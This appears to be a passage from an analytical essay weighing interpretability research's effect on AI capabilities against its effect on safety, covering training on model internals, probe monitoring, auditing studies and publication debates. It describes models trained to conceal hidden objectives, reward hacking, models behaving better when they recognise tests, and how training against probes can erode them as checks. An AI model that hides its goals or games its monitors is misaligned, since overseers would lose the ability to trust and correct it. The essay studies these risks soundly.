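A developer could then accept the arithmetic part of the update and reject the rest. Deleting the pirate part fails, because the model still trains on examples written in pirate-speak and eventually learns it anyway. McGrath writes that other algorithms can make the selection, although Goodfire's current methods mostly shape fairly simple behaviour. In the long run, a person could give feedback in plain language, or a language model with a written set of principles could decide what to keep from each example.

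McGrath presents this as alignment research, and it could well help with alignment. Models sometimes learn harmful habits from data that looks harmless, and a developer who saw this happening could stop it. But McGrath also expects the approach to need less data and bring a "dramatically better return to scale", which would be a capability gain.

### The objection: a target stops being a check

Some people in AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". The forum thread *goodfire and training on interpretability* gives the general reason, which is that an interpretability technique eventually gets worse if training puts pressure on it.

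Suppose a developer trains a model to behave honestly and then uses a probe to look for signs of deception. Finding none is new evidence that the model is honest if the probe played no part in training. But if training rewarded the model when the probe found none, the developer would expect that result whether or not the model had become honest. Losing this evidence matters most for problems that don't show up in behaviour, because behavioural tests can't replace the probe for those problems.

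Participants in the thread disagreed about whether choosing parts of an update avoids the problem. One argued that it does so only if the developer can interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands. Another offered a limited defence based on human compassion. People seem to have an inborn reward that responds to what they believe about a friend's happiness, even when the friend is far away, and compassion doesn't usually wear off with age. So some ways of connecting internals to a reward may be stable, though no theory yet identifies them.

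McGrath accepts that the tension is real and suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training, and slower, more thorough ones only to test the finished model. This would work less well if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things. McGrath calls every such solution hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

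The hallucination experiment provides a little evidence here. The reward probes worked about equally well on the activations of the original model and the trained one. The monitoring probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after, although the reward never depended on them directly. These results are encouraging, but they come from 360 steps on one fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change them.

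### The case for doing the research anyway

Some interpretability researchers defend work on these methods without recommending them for frontier models. They argue that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of what people want, and that whether a measure based on internals holds up worse than one based on behaviour is an empirical question. Internals might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. There are also many interpretability tools, and training on one may leave others intact.

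They add that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a final check, so it's unclear how much would be lost by using it in training. They also expect the risk to depend on the purpose of the training. Training a model to write tidier code probably does less damage to later audits than training it to look honest.

The critics' best reply is that companies may adopt a method because it makes models more useful, assume it does no harm, and leave others to prove otherwise. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and then its internals, but a developer who trains on the internals has no deeper level left to check. The two sides also disagree about how soon labs could start training on internals. Defenders of the research think changing training software is so difficult that a frontier lab would do it only for a major benefit. Others think a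 competent engineer could add a probe to reinforcement learning in a few days.

Some people who would welcome small experiments with interpretability tools in training object to a company selling such methods to frontier developers. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and critics couldn't see how investors would earn that back unless the company helped to train the most advanced models. Goodfire's funding announcement, *our series b*, lists interpretable training pipelines among the uses of the company's platform. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, customers pay $1,000 a month per user for Silico, the agent-based version of that platform, and research projects with Goodfire's engineers can cost millions.

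### What Goodfire said, and what happened next

McGrath wrote in the essay that Goodfire is not trying to build self-improving superintelligence and wants to use interpretability to learn from scientific models. Replying to critics, McGrath added that the leading AI companies were unlikely to be major customers because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could easily build the technology themselves. McGrath would endorse training on internals in a frontier run only with a strong solution for keeping an independent check.

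But McGrath declined to rule these companies out as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or methods that help alignment and bring a small, limited gain in capability, such as ways to reduce hallucinations.

Nine months after the essay, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the job as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with findings going mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's account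 of the report, Goodfire turned the offer down.

None of this shows that OpenAI uses Goodfire's probes as a reward, and McGrath had said that Goodfire might sell monitoring. But if researchers keep adjusting a training run until a monitor stops raising alarms, they still select for models that pass it, though more slowly than a reward would.

### Use at frontier labs

The public evidence from 2026 shows frontier labs using model internals to monitor training, but no lab has said that it rewards a released model based on a probe's output. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated monitoring pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning. The pipeline used sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating on the task.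 *Qwen-Scope* goes beyond monitoring to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a published toolkit doesn't show that Alibaba trained its main models that way.

A probe built for monitoring can easily be used in training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating in real time. A lab could use them to alert its staff, or to filter training data by discarding every flagged attempt before the model learns from it.

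Labs can also cross this line by accident. Developers often want to keep a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, out of the training signal so that it remains a reliable record. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* collects cases in which this failed. According to the post, one technical error affected both Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Written reasoning is much easier to keep track of than a set of probes, so a promise to reserve some interpretability tools for testing would need careful checking.

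### One result, counted twice

Prasad and colleagues' result is both a safety improvement and a capability gain, because a model that makes fewer false claims is safer and customers will pay more for it. Detecting reward hacking likewise removes a dangerous behavior and stops a developer from wasting computation on attempts that taught the model to cheat. Researchers who want to publish only what helps safety can't use the subject of such findings to decide which ones to publish.

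Gemma became more accurate in long factual answers but did not improve at mathematics or general knowledge. The link to interpretability is closer than it was for H3 or Engram, because the probes are part of the method and not just an inspiration for it. It is harder to judge how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, since other teams were already building hallucination probes and a conventional reward model might have achieved something similar.

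Cheap rewards from probes could matter more for acceleration than this one result does. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If probes could score work that is hard to check, developers could use reinforcement learning on many more tasks. Prasad and colleagues hope to try the method on flattery and long-winded code. But their probes were trained on labels from a stronger model with web access, and a frontier lab has no stronger model to use. It would have to get labels from human experts or slow checks, and could then use probes trained on those labels to score many more answers.

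## Measurements of the overall effect on capabilities and on safety

The cases so far show the gains from individual findings. Judging interpretability as a whole also requires comparing those gains with gains from other sources and estimating how much the research has improved safety. No published study measures interpretability's total effect on either capabilities or safety. But several studies break AI progress into its sources, which gives a rough upper limit on interpretability's contribution to capabilities, and a few experiments test what interpretability adds to safety work.

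### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually estimate it as the growth in capability that more training compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some of this growth comes from better data rather than better algorithms. The term "algorithmic progress" is therefore a little misleading.

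Researchers usually measure capability improvements as compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its gain is 3×. One estimate put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify which inventions produced that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

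They swapped out parts of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes were worth less than 2×. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023:

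| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes whose benefit doesn't grow with scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference, or that their extrapolation is inaccurate.

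Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of data and model design by training small models on different combinations of open model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain, while switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, gave a 3.7× gain, or about 1.24× a year.

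Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Much of this design work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and measures of compute efficiency don't capture this. Careful data selection may also help small models more than large ones.

### How large interpretability's share could be

The two largest items in Gundlach and colleagues' table did not come from research on transformer circuits. The transformer dates from 2017, four years before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. The better balance between model size and data came from training many models and comparing their losses. Circuits research could therefore have contributed only to the smaller changes, which total 2.6× over eleven years, and to some part of the unexplained 6.5×.

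Patel and Han's 3.7× is also an upper bound on interpretability's contribution. It covers optimisers, position encodings, normalisation and activation functions, but none of the designs discussed in the earlier sections, so interpretability's share of it is probably close to zero. Gated attention and the linear-attention hybrids reached large commercial models only in 2025, too late for either study to include them.

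Hyena used about 18% less computation than a transformer, an efficiency gain of 1.22×. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a common estimate for pretraining, that gain equals about two months of progress. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. At tenfold, the gain equals one month of progress. Both conversions to months assume that the saving holds in large models and that interpretability deserves all the credit. The second assumption greatly overstates the role of interpretability in Hyena.

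Adding up many such cases would overstate their total effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate efficiency gains from their experiments and got 21.7×, but a model with all the changes at once was only 7.9× more efficient because the gains partly overlapped.

There are several reasons to think the ceilings might be too low for the present, though:

- Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million weights. A design can look useless at that size and still help a lot at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1× in a small training run and 4× in a run with 100,000 times the compute.
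- Neither study counts savings when a model runs. Kimi Linear's 75% smaller KV cache wouldn't show up in them, and neither would anything StreamingLLM or DuoAttention achieved. Much of what people credit to research on attention is of this kind.
- Both studies leave out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which depend on this stage of training. Goodfire's probe rewards would count here too.
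- Large labs have become more willing to change their architectures. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues for the importance of data but also notes bigger changes to model design than in 2022 to 2024, when labs mostly scaled up.

The most recent evidence from inside a frontier lab also points to algorithms. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

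Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who suggest that growing compute may explain most of what people measure as algorithmic progress. Their study ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, while Kaplan describes recent models after all their training. If Kaplan is right, a useful idea about training or architecture is worth more than the older figures imply. But Kaplan gives no breakdown by architecture, data and reinforcement learning, so the statement is no reason to raise the estimate for interpretability.

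All of these studies sort gains by what changed in the model or its training, not by where the idea came from.

### Who builds on interpretability research

The best evidence on where ideas come from is in *From Insights to Actions* by Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024). They collected 185,384 papers, starting with all those published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and adding every paper that cited them or was cited by them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

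Most citations to papers on interpretability and analysis came from outside that subfield. The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of 456 outside papers that the database Semantic Scholar listed as strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of these outside papers proposed new methods, which contradicts the common complaint that nobody uses interpretability research to build anything.

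However, of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than people who didn't. Respondents considered it most important for work on bias and reasoning, and least important for engineering large language models, where 31% said it didn't matter.

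These results are only loosely relevant to mechanistic interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues count any paper that aims to understand language models more deeply, including purely behavioural studies. Their starting set leaves out the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and blog posts by Anthropic and others, where much of the mechanistic work appears. The data also end before most of the designs described in the earlier sections reached production.

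A study that measured interpretability's share would have to combine both kinds of evidence. Researchers could list every change to architecture and training in a set of leading models and measure each one's compute-equivalent gain at several scales and its memory savings. They would then trace the idea behind each change through dated internal documents and interviews, and look for teams that reached the same design without the interpretability finding. The time between the original design and the independent one would give a rough estimate of the finding's counterfactual contribution. Outsiders could do much of this now for open models such as Qwen and Kimi, but they would need the labs' records for closed models.

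### Safety scores that track capability

The safety side has a different problem. Some improvements that developers report as safety gains come from making models more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a simple way to check:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard capability tests. They used 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Find the single weighted combination of these scores along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Each model's position on it is its capability score. For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation.
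3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse.

If the correlation is high, a developer can raise the safety score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety. They treat correlations below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with higher scores always meaning safer:

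| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
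| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, but the result can depend on the metric. For calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one standard measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had only 20.1%.

Later work supports this caution about metrics. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined safety tests for AI agents. On R-Judge, where a model has to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of past actions, one accuracy measure correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated with MMLU at 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared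 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. So a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well.

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it has no well-established benchmarks. Even with a benchmark, their method couldn't measure whether interpretability research improves capabilities, because it compares properties of finished models, and interpretability is something researchers do to a model. If someone scored how well current tools explain each of 30 models, a high correlation with capability would show that stronger models tend to be easier to explain, but not whether the research had made them stronger.

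A better suited study would apply one interpretability technique to many models and record how much each model's safety and capability scores change. The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues improved truthfulness without a gain in general ability, but it is only one data point of this kind.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest discounting the improvement in truthfulness further, though. If truthfulness rises with capability anyway, some of the improvement would have come with the next, larger model. The counterfactual safety gain is probably larger for problems that scaling doesn't fix, such as sycophancy.

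### What interpretability has delivered for safety

The most direct tests are auditing exercises, in which researchers hide a problem in a model and see whether others can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

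The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but also behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the exercise shows the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability. Outside an exercise, the training data might not contain any text that reveals the problem.

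Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents with similar tools. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), comes closest to isolating what interpretability adds. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model doesn't disclose, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its answers. Some tools that worked well on their own made little difference when the agent used them, which may reflect how agents use these tools as much as the tools themselves. The behaviours were also planted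 by fine-tuning, which may leave different traces from problems that arise in ordinary training.

Interpretability has a clearer advantage where behaviour can mislead, such as when a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, published in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations connected with recognising artificial situations. When they suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Behavioural testing alone couldn't easily have shown this, and Anthropic reported the result as part of its pre-release assessment. Anthropic has since also used sparse-autoencoder features to monitor training, as the previous section described.

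Google DeepMind reached a less favourable view of sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. Probes that used about 20 sparse-autoencoder features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

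In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Instead, it would start from specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and judge progress on tasks by results that anyone can measure. Other groups still pursue the more ambitious goal, and Nanda and colleagues didn't argue that everyone should stop.

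*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, reports that DeepMind's research informed probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. This is probably the clearest case of interpretability research protecting a widely used product. Probes are among the field's oldest and simplest tools, and they do not require an understanding of how the model works.

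## Arguments and expert opinion on whether the research does more good than harm

Nobody has measured the net effect of interpretability research, so people deciding whether to do or publish it rely on arguments. Most of these appeared in 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss risks from advanced AI. That April, Hobbhahn and Chan published statements from five researchers alongside their own analysis, and a long discussion followed.

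The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The best-known critics wanted at least some of the research to continue, and several defenders agreed that some findings should stay private. They disagreed mainly about whether research can improve safety without also improving capabilities, and about who benefits more from a shared insight.

### Bushnaq's "one tech tree"

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq holds that the two kinds of gain can't be separated for long. The argument runs as follows:

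1. To align an advanced model reliably, researchers need to understand it in great depth.
2. Anyone who understands a model that well can also build a better one.
3. So interpretability research that makes real progress on alignment will also advance capabilities.

Bushnaq suggests that researchers would need to understand language models well enough, for example, to write one by hand in C, without training it, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Today's architectures came mostly from guesswork, and Bushnaq sees little sign that they are close to the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Someone with that much understanding could therefore probably improve on them a lot.

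In a comment on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Bushnaq wrote that "it's all one tech tree". In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions depend on which. Bushnaq expects the theory of neural networks to be like quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. Some insights may help safety or capabilities a little more, but researchers would often learn which ones only years after publication.

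The bluntest reply came in May 2023 from a commenter on another forum post, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*. The commenter asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research, another name for interpretability, had decisively influenced, and said such research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The commenter wrote that safety and capabilities may be hard to separate in theory, but that researchers can separate them by applying a safety method to a model and measuring how its safety scores and general performance change.

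That test works for methods that change a model. Goodfire's hallucination experiment, for example, reduced false claims without raising general benchmark scores. But the test would have missed the case people were worried about, the paper on induction heads. That paper didn't improve any model, so its measured capability effect would have been zero, although it later informed the design of H3.

Many techniques for making networks more interpretable, such as forcing information through a bottleneck or splitting the network into modules, also make them perform worse. Stephen Casper, one of the five researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked, differed from the view above and thought it might be especially important to publish work on these techniques. But his point doesn't apply to research that explains ordinary models without changing them, which makes up most of the disputed cases.

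At researchers' current level of understanding, interpretability work can improve safety without improving capabilities, or the reverse. Google DeepMind's probes detect misuse of Gemini and were not meant to make it more capable. The work on retrieval heads helped cut memory use without making any model safer. These examples don't refute Bushnaq's claim, which concerns a much deeper understanding that nobody has yet.

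### Who gains more from a shared insight

An insight that is equally useful for alignment and capabilities could still do net harm if far more people use it for capabilities. One commenter on Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called the field "net-bad" because any advance can serve either purpose, alignment is the harder problem, and fewer people work on it. James Payor, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, described a pattern that tends to repeat, in which researchers come to understand a network a little better and someone uses this to design a bigger or more complicated one that nobody understands.

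Another commenter on the same post drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. They argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, an extra insight does much more for interpretability's relative progress.

Invented numbers show how the same insight can seem to help either safety or capabilities more. If safety researchers produce 20 useful insights a year and capability researchers produce 1,000, one more insight that serves both adds 5% to the first total and 0.1% to the second. But if 100 people could use it for safety and 10,000 for capabilities, it has a hundred times as many chances to contribute to a more capable model as to a safer one. Which side gains more depends on whether an insight is worth more in a field with few ideas or in one with many people to use it.

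Someone replying to the "net-bad" comment explained why scarcity might matter more. Capability research may be easier because there are many ways to improve a model, in which case one more adds little. If there are hardly any ways to align a model, one that works could be enormously valuable. The history of attention designs supports the point about capabilities, because labs had several ways to get similar savings. The point about alignment is harder to judge, and the same person admitted that the bar for alignment might be so high that most interpretability work doesn't help with it at all.

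The "net-bad" commenter didn't want to stop the field either, but wanted it to focus on narrower questions, such as what a model values and how training changes those values. This commenter expected a general solution to superposition to do more harm than good if very advanced AI was still far off, because capability researchers would have years to build on it. The sooner such AI arrived, the better the commenter expected a general solution to look.

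### Rare findings and decisions that can't be reversed

Hobbhahn and Chan argue that past publications that did no harm are weak evidence that future ones will be safe, because a few findings account for most of the impact. Most papers have almost no effect, but the one that introduced the transformer changed the whole field. If a researcher's five minor publications have done no harm, the researcher can't conclude that a major one will be safe.

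A clean record proves little if dangerous findings are rare. Suppose one notable finding in 50 would speed up capabilities a lot (an invented figure). The chance that 30 notable findings would all be harmless is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A clean record is stronger evidence against dangerous findings being common. If one in ten were dangerous, the chance of 30 harmless ones would be only about 4%.

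Hobbhahn and Chan concede that the benefits are just as concentrated. A breakthrough on superposition might let researchers read a model's computations far better, and might also cut the computing power transformers need by a factor of ten.

Those who favor caution also point out that researchers can publish a private finding later but can't take back a published one, because even if they delete the page, people will have saved copies or will remember the idea. They conclude that researchers who are unsure whether to publish should wait.

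Waiting to publish keeps safety researchers outside the group from using the finding. It helps only if the group learns something while it waits, for instance by asking experienced colleagues or testing whether the finding improves a small model. If Bushnaq is right that a finding's main use often becomes clear only years after publication, the group won't learn much by waiting a few months.

### Soares's case for closing the research later

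Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Soares calls interpretability some of the best research available for improving humanity's odds. Soares thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing it would slow its growth. But if the field ever came to understand models well enough to make a strategic difference, Soares expected it to find serious capability improvements first, and thought researchers would need to be working in private by then.

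Soares had in mind a private network of researchers from different organisations, who would share everything freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to push the capability frontier. He acknowledged that this would slow research down and left researchers to weigh the trade-off. He thought it far more urgent to stop publishing research that aims directly at capabilities.

The *Request* post, also by Soares, made that last distinction explicit. It asked people to stop work aimed directly at advancing capabilities, but exempted those who advance them only as a regrettable side effect of alignment work. A commenter named M. Y. Zuo objected that everyone who read the request would put themselves in the exempt group. Another reader thought the exemption weakened the request but didn't make it useless.

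Researchers who plan to share findings only within a closed network also have to know when to start. One commenter on Soares's interpretability post suggested "going dark" once researchers feel they are really getting somewhere, with confidentiality agreements and a list of trusted people. The induction-head work suggests that this feeling is a poor guide. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in two-layer toy models, and its influence on H3 became visible only after both papers on it were public.

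Bushnaq concluded that researchers should set up agreements and secure channels before anyone needs them. Another worry in the comments was that if only cautious people hold back, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and believe more capable models will turn out aligned anyway.

### Segerie's doubts about the benefits

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked the other side of the balance. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Segerie went through a list of 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce risk, compiled by Neel Nanda, and rejected most of them. The argument has three premises:

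1. For almost every safety purpose, some other method works better. To find out whether a model deceives people, for example, it is easier to test it with prompts or to monitor its written reasoning than to search its activations.
2. The research uses up talent. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 projects were about interpretability.
3. Its results can help capabilities, and developers will find this use easier because they have clear measures of capability and no clear measures of safety.

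Segerie concluded that most people who want to reduce risk should work on something other than interpretability, such as technical work for AI governance, though some should stay in the field. Segerie also warned that studying a few circuits can give people a false sense of control by leading them to believe they understand a model.

The researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, replying that this is the wrong way to reason about new science because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that were very hard to imagine beforehand. This answers the first premise well, but it makes the third one worse, because unforeseen uses include harmful ones.

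There also seems to be a tension in calling the research too weak to help safety but strong enough to help capabilities. A commenter on Wache's case study made the general point that anyone pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability should expect little from it for either purpose. The third premise offers a way to resolve this. To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers need an explanation with no important gaps, while an engineer who wants a lower perplexity can use part of an explanation and check the result in an afternoon. For example, the designers of H3 needed only a test that older models failed.

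Parts of the critique are now out of date. Segerie repeated Casper's observation that no leading model was publicly known to use an interpretability technique in production. That stopped being true when DeepMind built misuse probes for Gemini. The first premise has held up better, since the investigating agent in the AuditBench study did best with tools that only prompted the model.

Segerie's example of a harmful use, a method for making models generate text faster, is also weaker than it looks. The method resembles the logit lens, but Segerie notes that the paper it comes from doesn't cite the logit lens, so the engineers may well have arrived at the idea on their own.

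### Tools, scrutiny and recruits

The best argument against secrecy is probably one that the forum user 1a3orn made in a comment on Soares's post. Interpretability research produces software as well as theory, and software becomes good because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. People who want to keep the research private tend to imagine only a theory that a small group could work out. A closed network would have worse tools, and fewer people outside it would look inside their own models.

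1a3orn accepted that good public interpretability tools would probably speed up capabilities. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn would rather have a world where capabilities had arrived six months earlier and everyone could easily inspect their models than a world with neither the speed-up nor the tools. That preference depends on people using the tools for safety, but developers have at least as much reason to use them for debugging.

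Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers check their results more carefully when they know that others will read them. After Anthropic heavily promoted sparse autoencoders, outside researchers at DeepMind found that a simple probe detected harmful intent better than they did. If Anthropic had shared the method only with a small circle of people who believed in it, this weakness could have taken much longer to find. Segerie's worry about false confidence is therefore partly an argument for publishing.

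Another argument concerns recruitment. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish something, so it is better for them to publish interpretability work than capabilities papers. Payor replied that capabilities researchers give the most prestige to work that helps them, so a field that seeks their approval will drift towards such work. Payor thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was great but probably should not have been public.

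### Whether understandable models would be safer

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that if a theory of superposition made transformers both cheaper and easier to understand, the result could be better than a world in which capabilities grow through scale and trial and error, even if it arrived sooner. A commenter on *The Risk-Reward Tradeoff of Interpretability Research* (2023) similarly claimed that systems combining neural networks with explicit symbols might be more capable than today's models and still easier to control than a weaker model that nobody can interpret.

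Hobbhahn and Chan themselves raise the main objection, which is that engineers would soon combine and modify the new architecture by trial and error, and each change could make it harder to interpret. Another participant in the discussion noted that someone can build a system from well-understood parts and still not understand it.

So far there is little sign of the hoped-for effect, that developers would choose architectures because they are easier to understand. Alibaba and Moonshot adopted gated attention and linear-attention layers because these saved memory, trained more stably or predicted text better.

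### Choosing what to work on

Nanda and Casper both thought the debate put too much weight on publication. Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later led the work at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2023 that if publishing a result would do harm, it would usually have been better to research something else. Nanda cared more about the field's norms, and thought researchers should earn respect for finding out how models work. It would be sad, in Nanda's view, if the way to gain status was to make models better. Casper agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and added that anyone who does such work should have no financial stake in the results.

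Nanda still recommended one check before publication: whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Indirect effects, such as the people a paper attracts to the field, seemed to Nanda too hard to be worth tracing. Nanda considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard and thought a better understanding of superposition was well worth its side effects. Nanda also told newcomers to stop worrying, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a capability advance.

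Another of the five, who gave only the first name Richard, wanted researchers to publish almost everything and ranked the issue far down the list of things to worry about. Casper argued that interpretability was not the only safety work that deserved this scrutiny, since reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also came partly out of safety research, was already changing the world in 2023.

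### The decision as an inequality

These arguments are about different parts of one comparison. Take a finding that a researcher could either publish widely or share only with a trusted group. Wide publication is better if

$$p_s\,S \;>\; w\,p_c\,C\,k$$

The left side is the expected safety benefit. *S* is how many days of safety progress the finding brings forward if people outside the trusted group use it, and *p_s* is the chance that they do. The right side is the expected harm from acceleration. *p_c* is the chance that capability researchers use the finding, *C* is how many days of capability progress they gain from it, and *k* is the share of that gain they would not have made otherwise.

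The weight *w* is the number of days of safety progress needed to make up for one day of acceleration. If all that matters is whether safety methods are ready before dangerous AI arrives, *w* is 1, because one day of safety progress offsets one day of acceleration. Someone who thinks governments also need time to prepare would choose a higher value.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Routine circuit | Detection probe | General theory of how features are stored |
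|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extra safety use, *p_s* | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Safety progress if used, *S* | 2 days | 10 days | 200 days |
| **Expected benefit** | **0.4 days** | **5 days** | **60 days** |
| Chance of capability use, *p_c* | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| Acceleration if used, *C* | 5 days | 10 days | 300 days |
| Share not reached otherwise, *k* | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| **Expected harm, with *w* = 1** | **0.01 days** | **1.5 days** | **72 days** |
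| Better choice | Publish | Publish | Share privately |

The answer for the routine circuit would change only if publishing it sped up capabilities by more than 200 days instead of 5, and a circuit with that effect wouldn't be routine. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise consider it very low-risk to publish yet another circuit.

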